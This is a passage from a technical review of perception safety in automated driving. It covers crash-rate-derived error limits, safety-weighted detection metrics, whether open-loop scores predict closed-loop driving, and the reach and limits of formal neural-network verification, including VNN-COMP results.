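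Recent work often does not connect such a number to a component. *When and How Severely* (2026), on driving systems that combine vision and language, sets a budget for the share of severe outcomes in each scenario but treats deriving that budget from a societal risk level as out of scope. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, test a limit on the share of wrong detections that reach the planner, and they also take the limit as given. Leaving out the derivation is reasonable for a single paper, but it means a component can meet its published target without anyone knowing what crash rate that target corresponds to.

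### What engineers seldom know

The derivation also depends on a complete list of hazards. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the residual on a US classification of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the remaining 0.6 percent could serve as a starting point. But the classification is based on crashes by human drivers. An automated car may also crash in situations that people handle without thinking, such as a boat lying in the lane, and these may not appear in crash statistics.

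The list can also be incomplete within a known situation. The stopped-car calculation covers only missed detections and assumes that the car knows the position and speed of everything it detects. If the tracker mistook the stopped car for a moving one, the planner might also stop braking, and the 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ figure does not include crashes caused this way.

Rain makes both poor visibility and slippery roads more likely, so engineers cannot simply multiply the overall frequencies of the two. They also cannot assume, without testing, that a result from one condition holds in another. Patel and Jung adjusted a lidar detector to meet its error limit in one condition, then used the same setting in other conditions. When they counted every frame as independent, they found cases in which the detector exceeded its limit at long range and in rain. But frames from the same drive resemble each other,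 and when Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither KITTI nor nuScenes was large enough to show that the detector met any limit. The stopped-car bounds also treat each KITTI frame as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than 99 percent confidence suggests.

The figure of 14 misses also depends on the tracker, the brakes, the frame rate and the speed. If a new version of the tracker dropped a car after 4 missed frames instead of 9, a crash would need only 9 misses. In normal scenes, the probability of that pattern would rise roughly 900-fold, from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to about 0.01, even though the network had not changed. A tracker that keeps cars through more missed frames has the opposite effect, but it also keeps false detections for longer, which can cause needless braking. The team responsible for the detector may not control these factors or even know when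 they change.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the stopped-car case, including the 9 and 5 frames, for a different detector. To avoid relying on the exact count, it cautiously treats every single miss of a car in the relevant region as hazardous. As a result, many harmless misses count against the detector.

Retraining is easier to handle in principle, because Salay and colleagues designed their argument so that a new network changes only the error rates at the bottom. The hazards, exposure and test sets stay the same, and a program can recalculate everything above, which helps a team that retrains every few weeks. But a retrained network may miss just as many frames as the old one and concentrate its misses on fewer cars. The crash rate would then rise while the recalculated bound stayed the same, so the team has to check the correlation between misses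 as well as the error rates after each retraining.

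## Safety-weighted metrics and whether scores predict outcomes

To derive an error limit from a crash rate, engineers need a list of hazards, data on how often each one occurs and a model of the rest of the car. A team that only wants to know which of two detectors is safer may have none of these. Researchers have therefore designed metrics that produce a single score and give dangerous errors more weight.

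The obvious way to test a safety-weighted metric is to let the scored systems drive and see whether those with better scores crash less. In a 2023 review of earlier proposals, Schreier and colleagues found none whose designers had shown that the new metric predicted driving results better than ordinary average precision (AP).

### Weighting by distance, speed and severity

The simplest approach is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance, so that a car 10 metres away counts five times as much as one 50 metres away. But distance alone is a crude guide to danger, because a parked car beside the lane may be closer than a lorry that is about to cross the lane.

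Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, add speed, direction and the likely injuries. They start with ordinary scores for how many objects the detector finds and how well its boxes fit, with stricter demands on nearby objects. They then predict where the car and every other road user will be over the time the car needs to brake to a stop, plus 10 percent. If an object that the detector missed would come closer than a minimum safe distance, they estimate the impact speed and choose a factor:

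- 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect
- 0.75 if it could cause minor injuries
- 0.5 if it could cause serious injuries
- 0 if it would probably be fatal

The metric multiplies each frame's score by the lowest factor in that frame. Another factor reduces the score for late detection. It applies no penalty for delays of up to 0.1 seconds and falls to zero when the delay equals the braking time.

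In one street scene, a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100 percent and its recall 56 percent. The team had increased the recorded speeds to put a cyclist on a collision course. The detector missed the cyclist, and its safety score was 0.

The prediction step also removes objects that cannot affect the car. On a simulated country road with only two objects, one of them far away, a detector with a recall of 14 percent still had a safety score of 0.79.

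*EPSM*, a metric from December 2025 by some of the same researchers, replaces several of these steps with formulas. It gives each object a criticality based on the time to collision t, in seconds:

criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (t − 2.5)))

This is 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. The metric uses similar formulas for near misses and for vehicles approaching from behind, and takes the highest value. It estimates the severity of a possible collision using statistical models of real accidents. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, these models give a 5 percent chance of death and an 80 percent chance of serious injury, which the metric converts to a severity of 0.64.

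An object's weight is its criticality times its severity. The most dangerous miss counts 16 times and the next most dangerous 4 times, so even many easy detections cannot mask one very dangerous miss. In the junction scene where the F1 score never fell below 0.76, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 frames as the undetected vehicle approached.

*EPSM* also scores lane detection, because an undetected vehicle in the next lane is harmless only if the car stays in its own lane. It combines the object and lane scores into one that stays close to the worse of the two. For example, an object score of 0.04 with perfect lane detection gives a combined score of 0.16. The metric then subtracts a penalty if a missed object is inside a wrongly detected lane.

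The researchers applied *EPSM* to 159 simulated scenarios that each end in an accident. Their simulated detector had an average recall of 95 percent but an average safety score of only 0.55. They designed the simulated sensors to produce dangerous misses, and no car drove using the detector's output. The experiment shows that the metric responds to danger as intended, but it did not test whether the metric predicts crashes.

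### A ranking that changes

Suppose a scene contains a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, a car braking ahead and eight distant cars. The criticalities in this table come from the formula above, and the severity for cars is an assumption.

| Object | Time to collision | Criticality | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.5 s | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Braking car | 2.5 s | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
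| Each distant car | 4 s | 0.011 | 0.40 | 0.0044 |

Detector C misses only the pedestrian, and detector D misses three of the distant cars. C's ordinary recall is 90 percent and D's is 70 percent, so C ranks first. The ten weights add up to 0.845. C finds objects with 28 percent of this total weight and D finds objects with 98 percent, so D ranks first with the weights.

Volk and colleagues report that, on recordings from KITTI, two detectors ranked in the opposite order when compared by safety score instead of mean average precision (mAP). Faster R-CNN had a much higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). The difference in safety score is so small that slightly different factors in the score might well reverse it. A third detector, RRC, was best on both metrics.

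### Scoring the effect on the planner

Instead of choosing weights by hand, engineers can give a planner the true objects and then the detected objects, and measure how much its plan changes. Philion and colleagues developed this idea into a metric called planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds. The network divides the surroundings into squares of 30 by 30 centimetres and gives each a probability. If p is the probability of a square given the true objects and q its probability given the detected ones, the difference between the two maps is

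KL divergence = sum over all squares of p × ln(p/q)

PKL adds this up over the future moments. It is zero for a perfect detector.

In a simplified case, the planner has only two possible plans, braking and continuing, and gives braking a probability of 0.9 when it receives the true objects. If the detector misses the stopped vehicle ahead and the probability falls to 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(9) + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76. If it misses a distant parked car and the probability falls only to 0.88, the divergence is 0.002. The metric therefore weights the first miss almost 900 times as heavily as the second, without anyone setting those weights in advance.

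PKL also distinguishes between false alarms by how much they change the plan. In the nuScenes data, one leading detector scored worst when it reported a vehicle directly ahead that did not exist, which would have made the planner stop. It scored best when it reported several pedestrians who did not exist while the car was waiting at a traffic light, and the plan barely changed.

To test PKL, Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of error patterns in the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. They chose 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes detection score (NDS) disagreed. Of 730 answers, 79 percent matched PKL. This is evidence about people's intuitions rather than crashes, and the researchers acknowledge that some workers may not have understood the task.

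*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared PKL with mAP for three detectors. The two metrics ranked the detectors in the same order overall but differed in dense traffic, at junctions, at high speed, in rain and at night. One detector had an mAP of 0.49 both when the car was stationary and when it was moving slowly, but its PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.24. The paper also found a weakness in PKL. The planner is not given the car's route, so at a junction it may be unable to determine whether the car will turn left or right.

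### Training a network to avoid dangerous errors

A measure of danger can also guide training. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) begins with the example of a controller that uses camera images to keep a pendulum upright. When the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the controller push in the right direction, but an estimate of 0 makes it do nothing, and the pendulum may fall. Both errors are 0.2 radians, so ordinary training penalizes them equally.

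Corso and colleagues calculate a risk for each combination of true state and error. They simulate what the controller would do next, allowing for further errors, and take the average cost of the worst outcomes. A setting from 0 to 1 determines how small a share of the worst outcomes they use. This risk affects training in two ways. They add it to the ordinary loss, with a factor λ:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × risk(state, error)

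They also collect more training images of states in which an error makes a large difference:

weight of a state = risk with the worst error − risk with no error

A state in which a crash is unavoidable has a low weight, because even perfect perception would not help.

Their main test used a camera system that detects other aircraft so that a controller can climb or descend. They gave the highest weights to moments when the aircraft had just enough time left to escape. They then simulated 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision (within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally) if the aircraft took no action. The new loss alone helped slightly, the new training images alone reduced near collisions by 33 percent, and using both reduced them by 37 percent.

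Meanwhile, precision rose from 0.78 to 0.79 and recall from 0.38 to 0.39, changes no larger than the variation between training runs, so these scores alone would not have distinguished the two systems. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that ordinary scores can miss a large difference in safety. The encounters were simple, however: both aircraft flew straight and nearly head-on. Corso and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety. In the pendulum test, too much emphasis on the worst outcomes made the results worse again, probably because the system then treated failure as inevitable regardless of the camera's output.

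### Early studies of steering

All the scores so far are open-loop, meaning the system's outputs do not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test the system drives, usually in a simulator, and every decision changes what its sensors receive. Researchers compare the two by evaluating several systems both ways and correlating the results. A correlation of 1 means the two results rise together perfectly, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

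In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a range of networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. They compared each network's average steering error on recorded drives with its success in reaching destinations. The correlation was weak, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently.

This is partly because an average ignores the order of errors. If a car travelling at 35 km/h points one degree too far to the right, it drifts 17 centimetres sideways every second and leaves its lane within about ten seconds unless something corrects it. If the error alternates between left and right, the average size of the error is the same but the car stays in its lane. Codevilla and colleagues found better predictors by changing the error formula and including images from side-facing cameras.

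*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) studied individual scenarios. It covered three steering networks and more than 700 scenarios, which took around 350 hours to simulate. The group's first paper on the subject, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), used 50 random scenarios and set a threshold for each kind of test. An open-loop result was acceptable if the average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and a closed-loop result was acceptable if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

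Every large open-loop error in that study corresponded to a severe violation when the network drove, but many violations also occurred in scenarios where the open-loop error was small, so a small error gave little reassurance. The team also looked for conditions in which the two tests would agree, so that engineers could skip some simulations, but found none with a probability of agreement above 71 percent. Schreier and colleagues mention a later replication with improved methods that found a closer relationship.

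### Sixteen detectors in a simulator

Schreier and colleagues tested object detectors instead of steering networks. They trained eight lidar detectors and used two versions of each, one from halfway through training and one from the end. They ran all 16 in the same simulated car, with the same tracker and planner, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations.

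| Score for the detector | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision adjusted for heading errors | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Ordinary scores did well, and the two planner-based scores did worse than expected. This shows that a metric can use the car's own planner and still predict collisions less well than average precision. The result does not test PKL directly, because the two planner-based scores measure the distance between planned paths in metres.

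When Schreier and colleagues weighted average precision by inverse distance, its correlation with collisions rose from 0.903 to 0.955, but its correlation with the driving score fell. They explain that this weighting favours defensive cars, which hit fewer things but complete less of their routes.

Two features of the study make high correlations more likely. The team calculated the detector scores from the same simulated drives that produced the collisions, so the test data matched the driving conditions exactly. Half-trained detectors are also easy to tell from good ones. With only 16 detectors, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 0.85 correlation runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, so the order of the top few scores may be partly due to chance. The practical benefit is still large, since scoring a detector took about four minutes and driving with it took three days.

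### Eighty-two versions of a driving network

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, returned to networks that drive directly from sensor data. They created 82 versions of one design by varying its sensors, size, training time and share of connections switched off at random. These versions drove on the same 36 routes that Schreier and colleagues used.

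The two best error formulas from the 2018 study predicted the driving score poorly. One counts how often the network's choice of left, straight or right differs from the expert driver's, and its correlation with the score was 0.22. The other counts steering errors above a tenth of the expert's steering angle, and its correlation was 0.56. Aich and colleagues attribute the formulas' earlier success to much easier test conditions, in which the networks controlled only the steering.

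Their own metric gives more weight to errors in frames where the network is uncertain. They run the network several times on the same frame, switching off different connections each time, and use the variation in its outputs as the weight. The metric's correlation with driving scores was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier metric. It rose to 0.80 when they measured uncertainty by comparing separately trained networks. The metric needs no labels for surrounding objects, so it is easy to apply to large collections of recordings. However, a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in driving scores unexplained. The team also optimised coefficients in the metric, so a fully fair comparison would need new networks.

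The researchers repeated the experiment with small remote-controlled vehicles. The new metric did best in short, staged situations, but on longer outdoor routes the plain average error predicted the driving score better.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM is a benchmark designed to make open-loop tests more realistic. It takes a system's planned path for the next four seconds, simulates the car following it, and checks the result against recorded traffic. Its composite score is

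composite = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

where each term is a sub-score. Bench2Drive, by contrast, is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short simulated routes, each with a dangerous situation.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for 15 driving systems, eight of which had complete results on both benchmarks.

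| System | NAVSIM composite | No-collision sub-score | Progress sub-score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
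| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

They calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the systems. The composite had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score, followed by progress at 0.83, staying on the road at 0.71, time to collision at 0.59 and avoiding collisions at 0.45. With eight systems, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so only the correlations for the composite and progress are significant.

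The older standard measure, displacement error, is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's. Across seven systems, its rank correlation with the driving score was −0.36. The correlation should be negative, because a smaller error should mean better driving, but this one is not statistically significant. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists both measures for 11 systems and variants, and its figures give a similarly weak correlation of −0.26.

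SafeDrive fits worst. It has the highest sub-scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but ranks only fifth in driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving and NAVSIM has no equivalent penalty. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because they also say that the Bench2Drive protocol used for this comparison reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

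Adding the iPad system to the eight lowers the composite's correlation from 0.90 to 0.83. iPad has a NAVSIM composite of 91.7 but a Bench2Drive driving score of only 65.0. Its progress sub-score on NAVSIM is 88.0, so it is not overcautious. Guo and colleagues trained the design separately for each benchmark, using real recordings for NAVSIM and simulated ones for Bench2Drive. The two scores therefore come from different networks, whereas an engineer approving a car needs to know about one particular network.

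### Why the results differ

These studies report correlations ranging from almost zero to above 0.9. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because they compared different things.

Detection scores predict driving better than displacement error does. The main reason is probably that a detector's output has a correct answer, because the pedestrian is either there or not, while driving often has several good answers. If a human driver passed an obstacle on the left, a network that passes it safely on the right has a larger displacement error than one that follows the human closely but clips the obstacle.

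The range of systems also matters, because systems that differ greatly are easier to rank than similar ones. In the table above, the three systems with the lowest composites also have the three lowest driving scores, in the same order. The rank correlation is 0.90 across all eight systems but 0.60 without those three. Wang and colleagues cite a study by a Waymo team in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures well across different sizes of one family of networks, but not across different designs.

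Ceiling effects weaken the collision sub-score in particular. All eight systems score between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so small differences determine their order, and one unusual system, SafeDrive, strongly affects the correlation. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.45 to about 0.67. The low figure mostly shows that the test no longer separates good systems, and it is poor evidence that avoiding collisions in NAVSIM is unimportant.

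Other vehicles in NAVSIM follow their recorded paths even when the tested car cuts in front of them, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. The four-second limit also hides errors that build up over time, such as a slight delay that makes the car miss a green light. Aich and colleagues found that NAVSIM's composite score predicted driving performance less well in their reactive simulator than in the setting its designers had used, and they suspect that NAVSIM's assumptions about traffic are the reason.

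A driving score combines safety with progress. Under the stricter of Bench2Drive's two protocols, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5, and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. Two slow-driving penalties therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Wang and colleagues found that a score based only on progress and staying on the road, with no collision term, correlated with the driving score as well as the full composite did (0.90 for both). Correlations with collisions, which Schreier and colleagues reported, are more useful for judging safety, especially if the collisions are sorted by severity.

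### Objections to safety weighting

The weights are judgements. Volk and colleagues chose 0.75 and 0.5 by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into steps, and *EPSM*'s factors of 16 and 4 are choices too. The verbal ratings also differ, with a score of 0.5 rated "good" in the older metric and "bad" in *EPSM*, although it is described in both as a low probability of minor injuries.

Equal weights are also a judgement, and a worse one, since few people would say that missing a distant parked car is as bad as missing a pedestrian in the road. Engineers can check how much a conclusion depends on the weights. In the example with detectors C and D, D ranks first whenever the pedestrian counts for more than three distant cars, so people who disagree about the exact weight can still agree on the ranking. The reversal between YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN is narrow, so it deserves much less confidence.

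Planner-based metrics avoid most of these judgements but depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes an alternative to PKL and finds errors that the two metrics rate differently. In one scene, a perception error turned soft braking into a sharp jolt, with deceleration changing about 100 times as fast. The alternative metric detected serious errors of this kind that PKL missed.

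One reply is that danger does depend on the planner. In the stopped-car case, the number of missed frames that made a crash possible depended on the tracker and the brakes, so a metric that ignored them would be less accurate. It therefore makes sense to calculate the score with the planner that will be in the car, and to recalculate it whenever the planner changes. This makes it harder to compare detectors from different companies. It also does not help if the planner is poor, because a planner that barely reacts to pedestrians will make missing them look harmless.

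The objection about unforeseen hazards is harder to answer. Every metric described here relies on labelled objects, so an unlabelled boat lying in the lane has no weight. Predictions of movement can also be wrong. *EPSM* treats a pedestrian as fully critical within a circle whose radius is the distance the person covers in four seconds, or 5 to 6 metres at walking pace. If this rule is taken literally, the circle around someone standing still at the kerb has a radius of zero, even though that person may step into the road a second later.

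Risk-driven training could make such gaps worse, because it concentrates on the situations that its designers thought of. Volk and colleagues reduce the problem in one case by ignoring traffic lights when they decide which objects matter, so a vehicle that should stop at a red light still counts. A more general precaution is to also report ordinary recall. It does not help with unlabelled objects, but it does show when a network has become worse at detecting objects that a danger formula rates as unimportant. Philion and colleagues similarly recommend that PKL not be the only metric for detectors.

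### Ranking systems and limiting a crash rate

A correlation between a metric and collisions can help engineers choose the better of two detectors, but it cannot show that a car meets its safety goal. For that, they need a number with a unit, such as crashes per hour. If every car in the study by Schreier and colleagues had crashed ten times as often, all the correlations with collisions would have been the same.

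A weighted score could be converted to a crash rate if each weight were the measured probability that an error leads to a crash, and if the test data contained each situation as often as it occurs on the road. The sum of the weights of all errors in an hour of driving would then be the expected number of crashes per hour. This is the calculation by Salay and colleagues in another form, so it needs the same exposure data, and engineers would again have to allow for misses that continue from frame to frame. *EPSM*'s criticality of 0.5 at two and a half seconds is not a measured probability of a crash. A 37 percent reduction in simulated near collisions is a real improvement, but engineers cannot calculate from it how many near collisions will occur per flight hour.

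The closed-loop tests are also far too short to measure rare failures. The 36 routes in the two larger simulator studies total about 54 kilometres, and the 220 Bench2Drive routes total about 33. The best of the eight systems in the NAVSIM comparison completed only 70 percent of the Bench2Drive routes without a violation, so the correlations come from systems that still fail often.

Suppose one car fails in one of every two million dangerous encounters, as the safety goal in the BMW example allows, and another fails in one of every 20,000. The second car is 100 times more dangerous, but it has about a 99 percent chance of completing all 220 routes without a failure, so both cars would almost certainly get a perfect score.

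## What a formal proof about a network shows

A test covers only the inputs that someone ran. A formal proof covers every input in a set, including combinations that might occur once in a billion hours, so it seems well suited to the rare failures that a few hundred simulated routes cannot reveal. A verification tool takes a trained network f and a property of this form:

if x is in the input set, then f(x) is in the safe set

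The tool then proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in the set with an output outside the safe set), or gives up.

### Bounds and splitting

Most verification tools work best on networks of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(0, sum). Suppose a toy network receives a car's offset x from the lane centre, between −1 and 1 metre, and outputs the size y of a steering correction in degrees:

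h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method passes the range of x through the network layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. The method therefore bounds their sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The sum can't actually reach 2, because h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ is 1 only when x is −1.

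The tool can now split the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₂ is 0 and y is again at most 1. Both halves satisfy the limit, so the property holds for all x.

Better tools also keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2. When the tool adds these bounds, x cancels out and y ≤ 1 follows without splitting. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, so the best tools combine such lines with splitting.

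Splitting makes verification slow. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds show that many neurons are always on or always off for the inputs in question, so the tool has to split only the rest.

### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property. The layer-by-layer calculation without splitting is sound but incomplete, because it leaves the limit of 1.5 undecided. Splitting makes it complete for ReLU networks, although it may take too long to be practical.

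It is unsound to declare a property proved because a search found no violations. If someone tests the toy network only at −0.9, 0 and 0.9, the largest output is 0.9 and a limit of 0.95 appears to hold, but at x = 1 the output is 1. One competition tool, SobolBox, works roughly this way, with a much more sophisticated search, and its developer describes its positive results as unsound.

For a safety argument, soundness matters more. An undecided property tells engineers to do more work, but a false proof tells them to stop.

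### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the classic case for these methods. Its advice comes from a table that needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory even after heavy reduction, while a recent flight computer has about half a gigabyte. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the encounter (such as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft) and five outputs, one for each possible advisory.

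Engineers can describe a dangerous situation directly as a range for each of these five inputs. For example, they can require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a verification tool for ReLU networks, and applied it to ten properties of this kind. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* calls it the first solver of its type designed for deep networks, but notes that the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

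Current tools solve these problems easily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool needed about two seconds for many of them. The property holds in 139 cases, and the tools found a counterexample in the other 47. Each counterexample is an exact encounter, which engineers can simulate to see whether the wrong advice would matter.

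### Image networks

An image network has thousands or millions of inputs, and none of them means anything alone. Engineers therefore usually verify robustness around one particular picture c:

if no pixel value in x differs from c by more than ε, then x gets the same label as c

A typical ε is 1/255, so a pixel with a brightness of 120 may change to 119 or 121. Researchers became interested in this property because of adversarial examples, which are pictures that a network labels differently after changes too small for people to notice.

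Since a robust network can still be wrong, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a tool also proves robustness. One network in the 2026 competition labels 83.5 percent of small colour pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy is 66.0 percent for changes of up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, has an ordinary accuracy of 57.2 percent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent. Current training methods evidently reduce ordinary accuracy when they increase provable robustness. In a pedestrian detector, the lost accuracy would far outweigh the added robustness.

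Certified accuracy is also still an average over a test set, and each proof covers only a tiny neighbourhood of one picture.

### What the tools could do in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. The organisers run them on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95.4 percent. It won again in 2026 with 3,164 of 3,373, or 93.8 percent. The share fell because the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24, not because the tools got worse. Seven of the eight added sets had been in a side track the year before. Almost a third of the 2026 problems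 concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), and without these the winner's share drops to 91 percent.

The individual sets are more informative. The table gives α,β-CROWN's share of settled problems, whether by proof or by counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
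| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 100% | 100% |

Only the CIFAR-100 result improved clearly. A network's size also doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are the second-smallest networks in the table but among the hardest to verify, because a transformer contains more complicated operations than a ReLU network. For the traffic signs, every problem that the tools settled in both years was a counterexample, so no tool proved any of these networks robust around a picture.

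The benchmark closest to a pedestrian detector uses a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector. The task is to prove or disprove that at least one box still identifies the same object after small changes to the picture. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 61 of the 72 problems in 2025 and 66 in 2026.

The National Academies committee drew on the 2023 competition when it judged that verification tools are orders of magnitude behind current perception models. That judgement does not hold by parameter count alone, since VGG16 is a full-sized network. But VGG16 has been in the competition since 2022, so the largest network has not grown in four years. The competition also has only 18 problems for VGG16, some of which change just one pixel.

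The judgement still holds by other measures. A standard vision transformer, ViT-Base, has about 86 million parameters, over 1,000 times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. The simplified YOLO takes 52-by-52-pixel images, and a full-HD camera image has about 770 times as many pixels. However, one set of six problems from Collins Aerospace has a camera-sized input of 1.2 million values. The tools settled all six in both years, but each time by finding a counterexample, which is evidently much easier in a large input space than proving that none exists.

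### Wrong proofs

Verification tools can have bugs. In 2026 the tools gave 1,135 wrong answers in the main track. A new tool, Agate, gave 955 of them, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Seven other tools gave the remaining 180, including one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN. These totals include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. Invalid counterexamples are far less dangerous because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

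False proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers usually detect one only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have been better, but it solved far fewer of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave 10 wrong answers on other problems. The transformer problems excluded every picture for which their creators could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

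Similarly, in 2025 a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that were off by up to a millionth, 19 of these proofs counted as wrong.

To reduce this risk, some problem sets now include known answers or hidden counterexamples, which make it easier to catch an unsound tool. As a longer-term goal, the organisers also hope to require proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Until then, engineers would do well to run two independent tools, and they have more to choose from than before. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it came second in 2026 without a wrong answer.

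### From a proof to a safety goal

Even a correct proof supports a safety goal only if four premises hold:

- The input set contains the disturbances that occur in real use.
- A violation of the property would contribute to the hazard.
- The deployed program calculates the same outputs as the network in the proof.
- The property of the component, together with the rest of the system, prevents the hazard.

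**The input set.** Inside the proved set, the chance of a violation is zero. What matters for a safety goal is therefore how often the system leaves the set:

P(violation) ≤ P(input outside the proved set)

A proof can support the limit of one failure in two million encounters with a stopped vehicle only if no more than one encounter in two million produces inputs outside the set. This is feasible for ACAS Xu, where a property can cover whole ranges of speeds and distances. Current methods cannot achieve this for a camera, because almost every new image lies outside the small neighbourhoods around the test pictures. Low sun or snow changes many pixels by far more than 1/255.

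Some researchers have tried more realistic disturbances. MetaRoom, another set of competition problems, tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of 100 problems, but the camera moves only around a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 40 km/h moves about 100,000 times as far between two lidar frames.

The property proved may not be the one that matters for safety. A network violates robustness if a small change to the image makes it label a car as a lorry, but the planner would brake for either. The YOLO property may hold even when the box moves, and an error in the estimated distance can make the car brake too late. In the stopped-car case, a crash also required at least 14 missed frames. A robustness proof for one frame rules out misses caused by slight noise in that frame, but it does not cover the unusual vehicle that the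 detector misses in all 55 frames.

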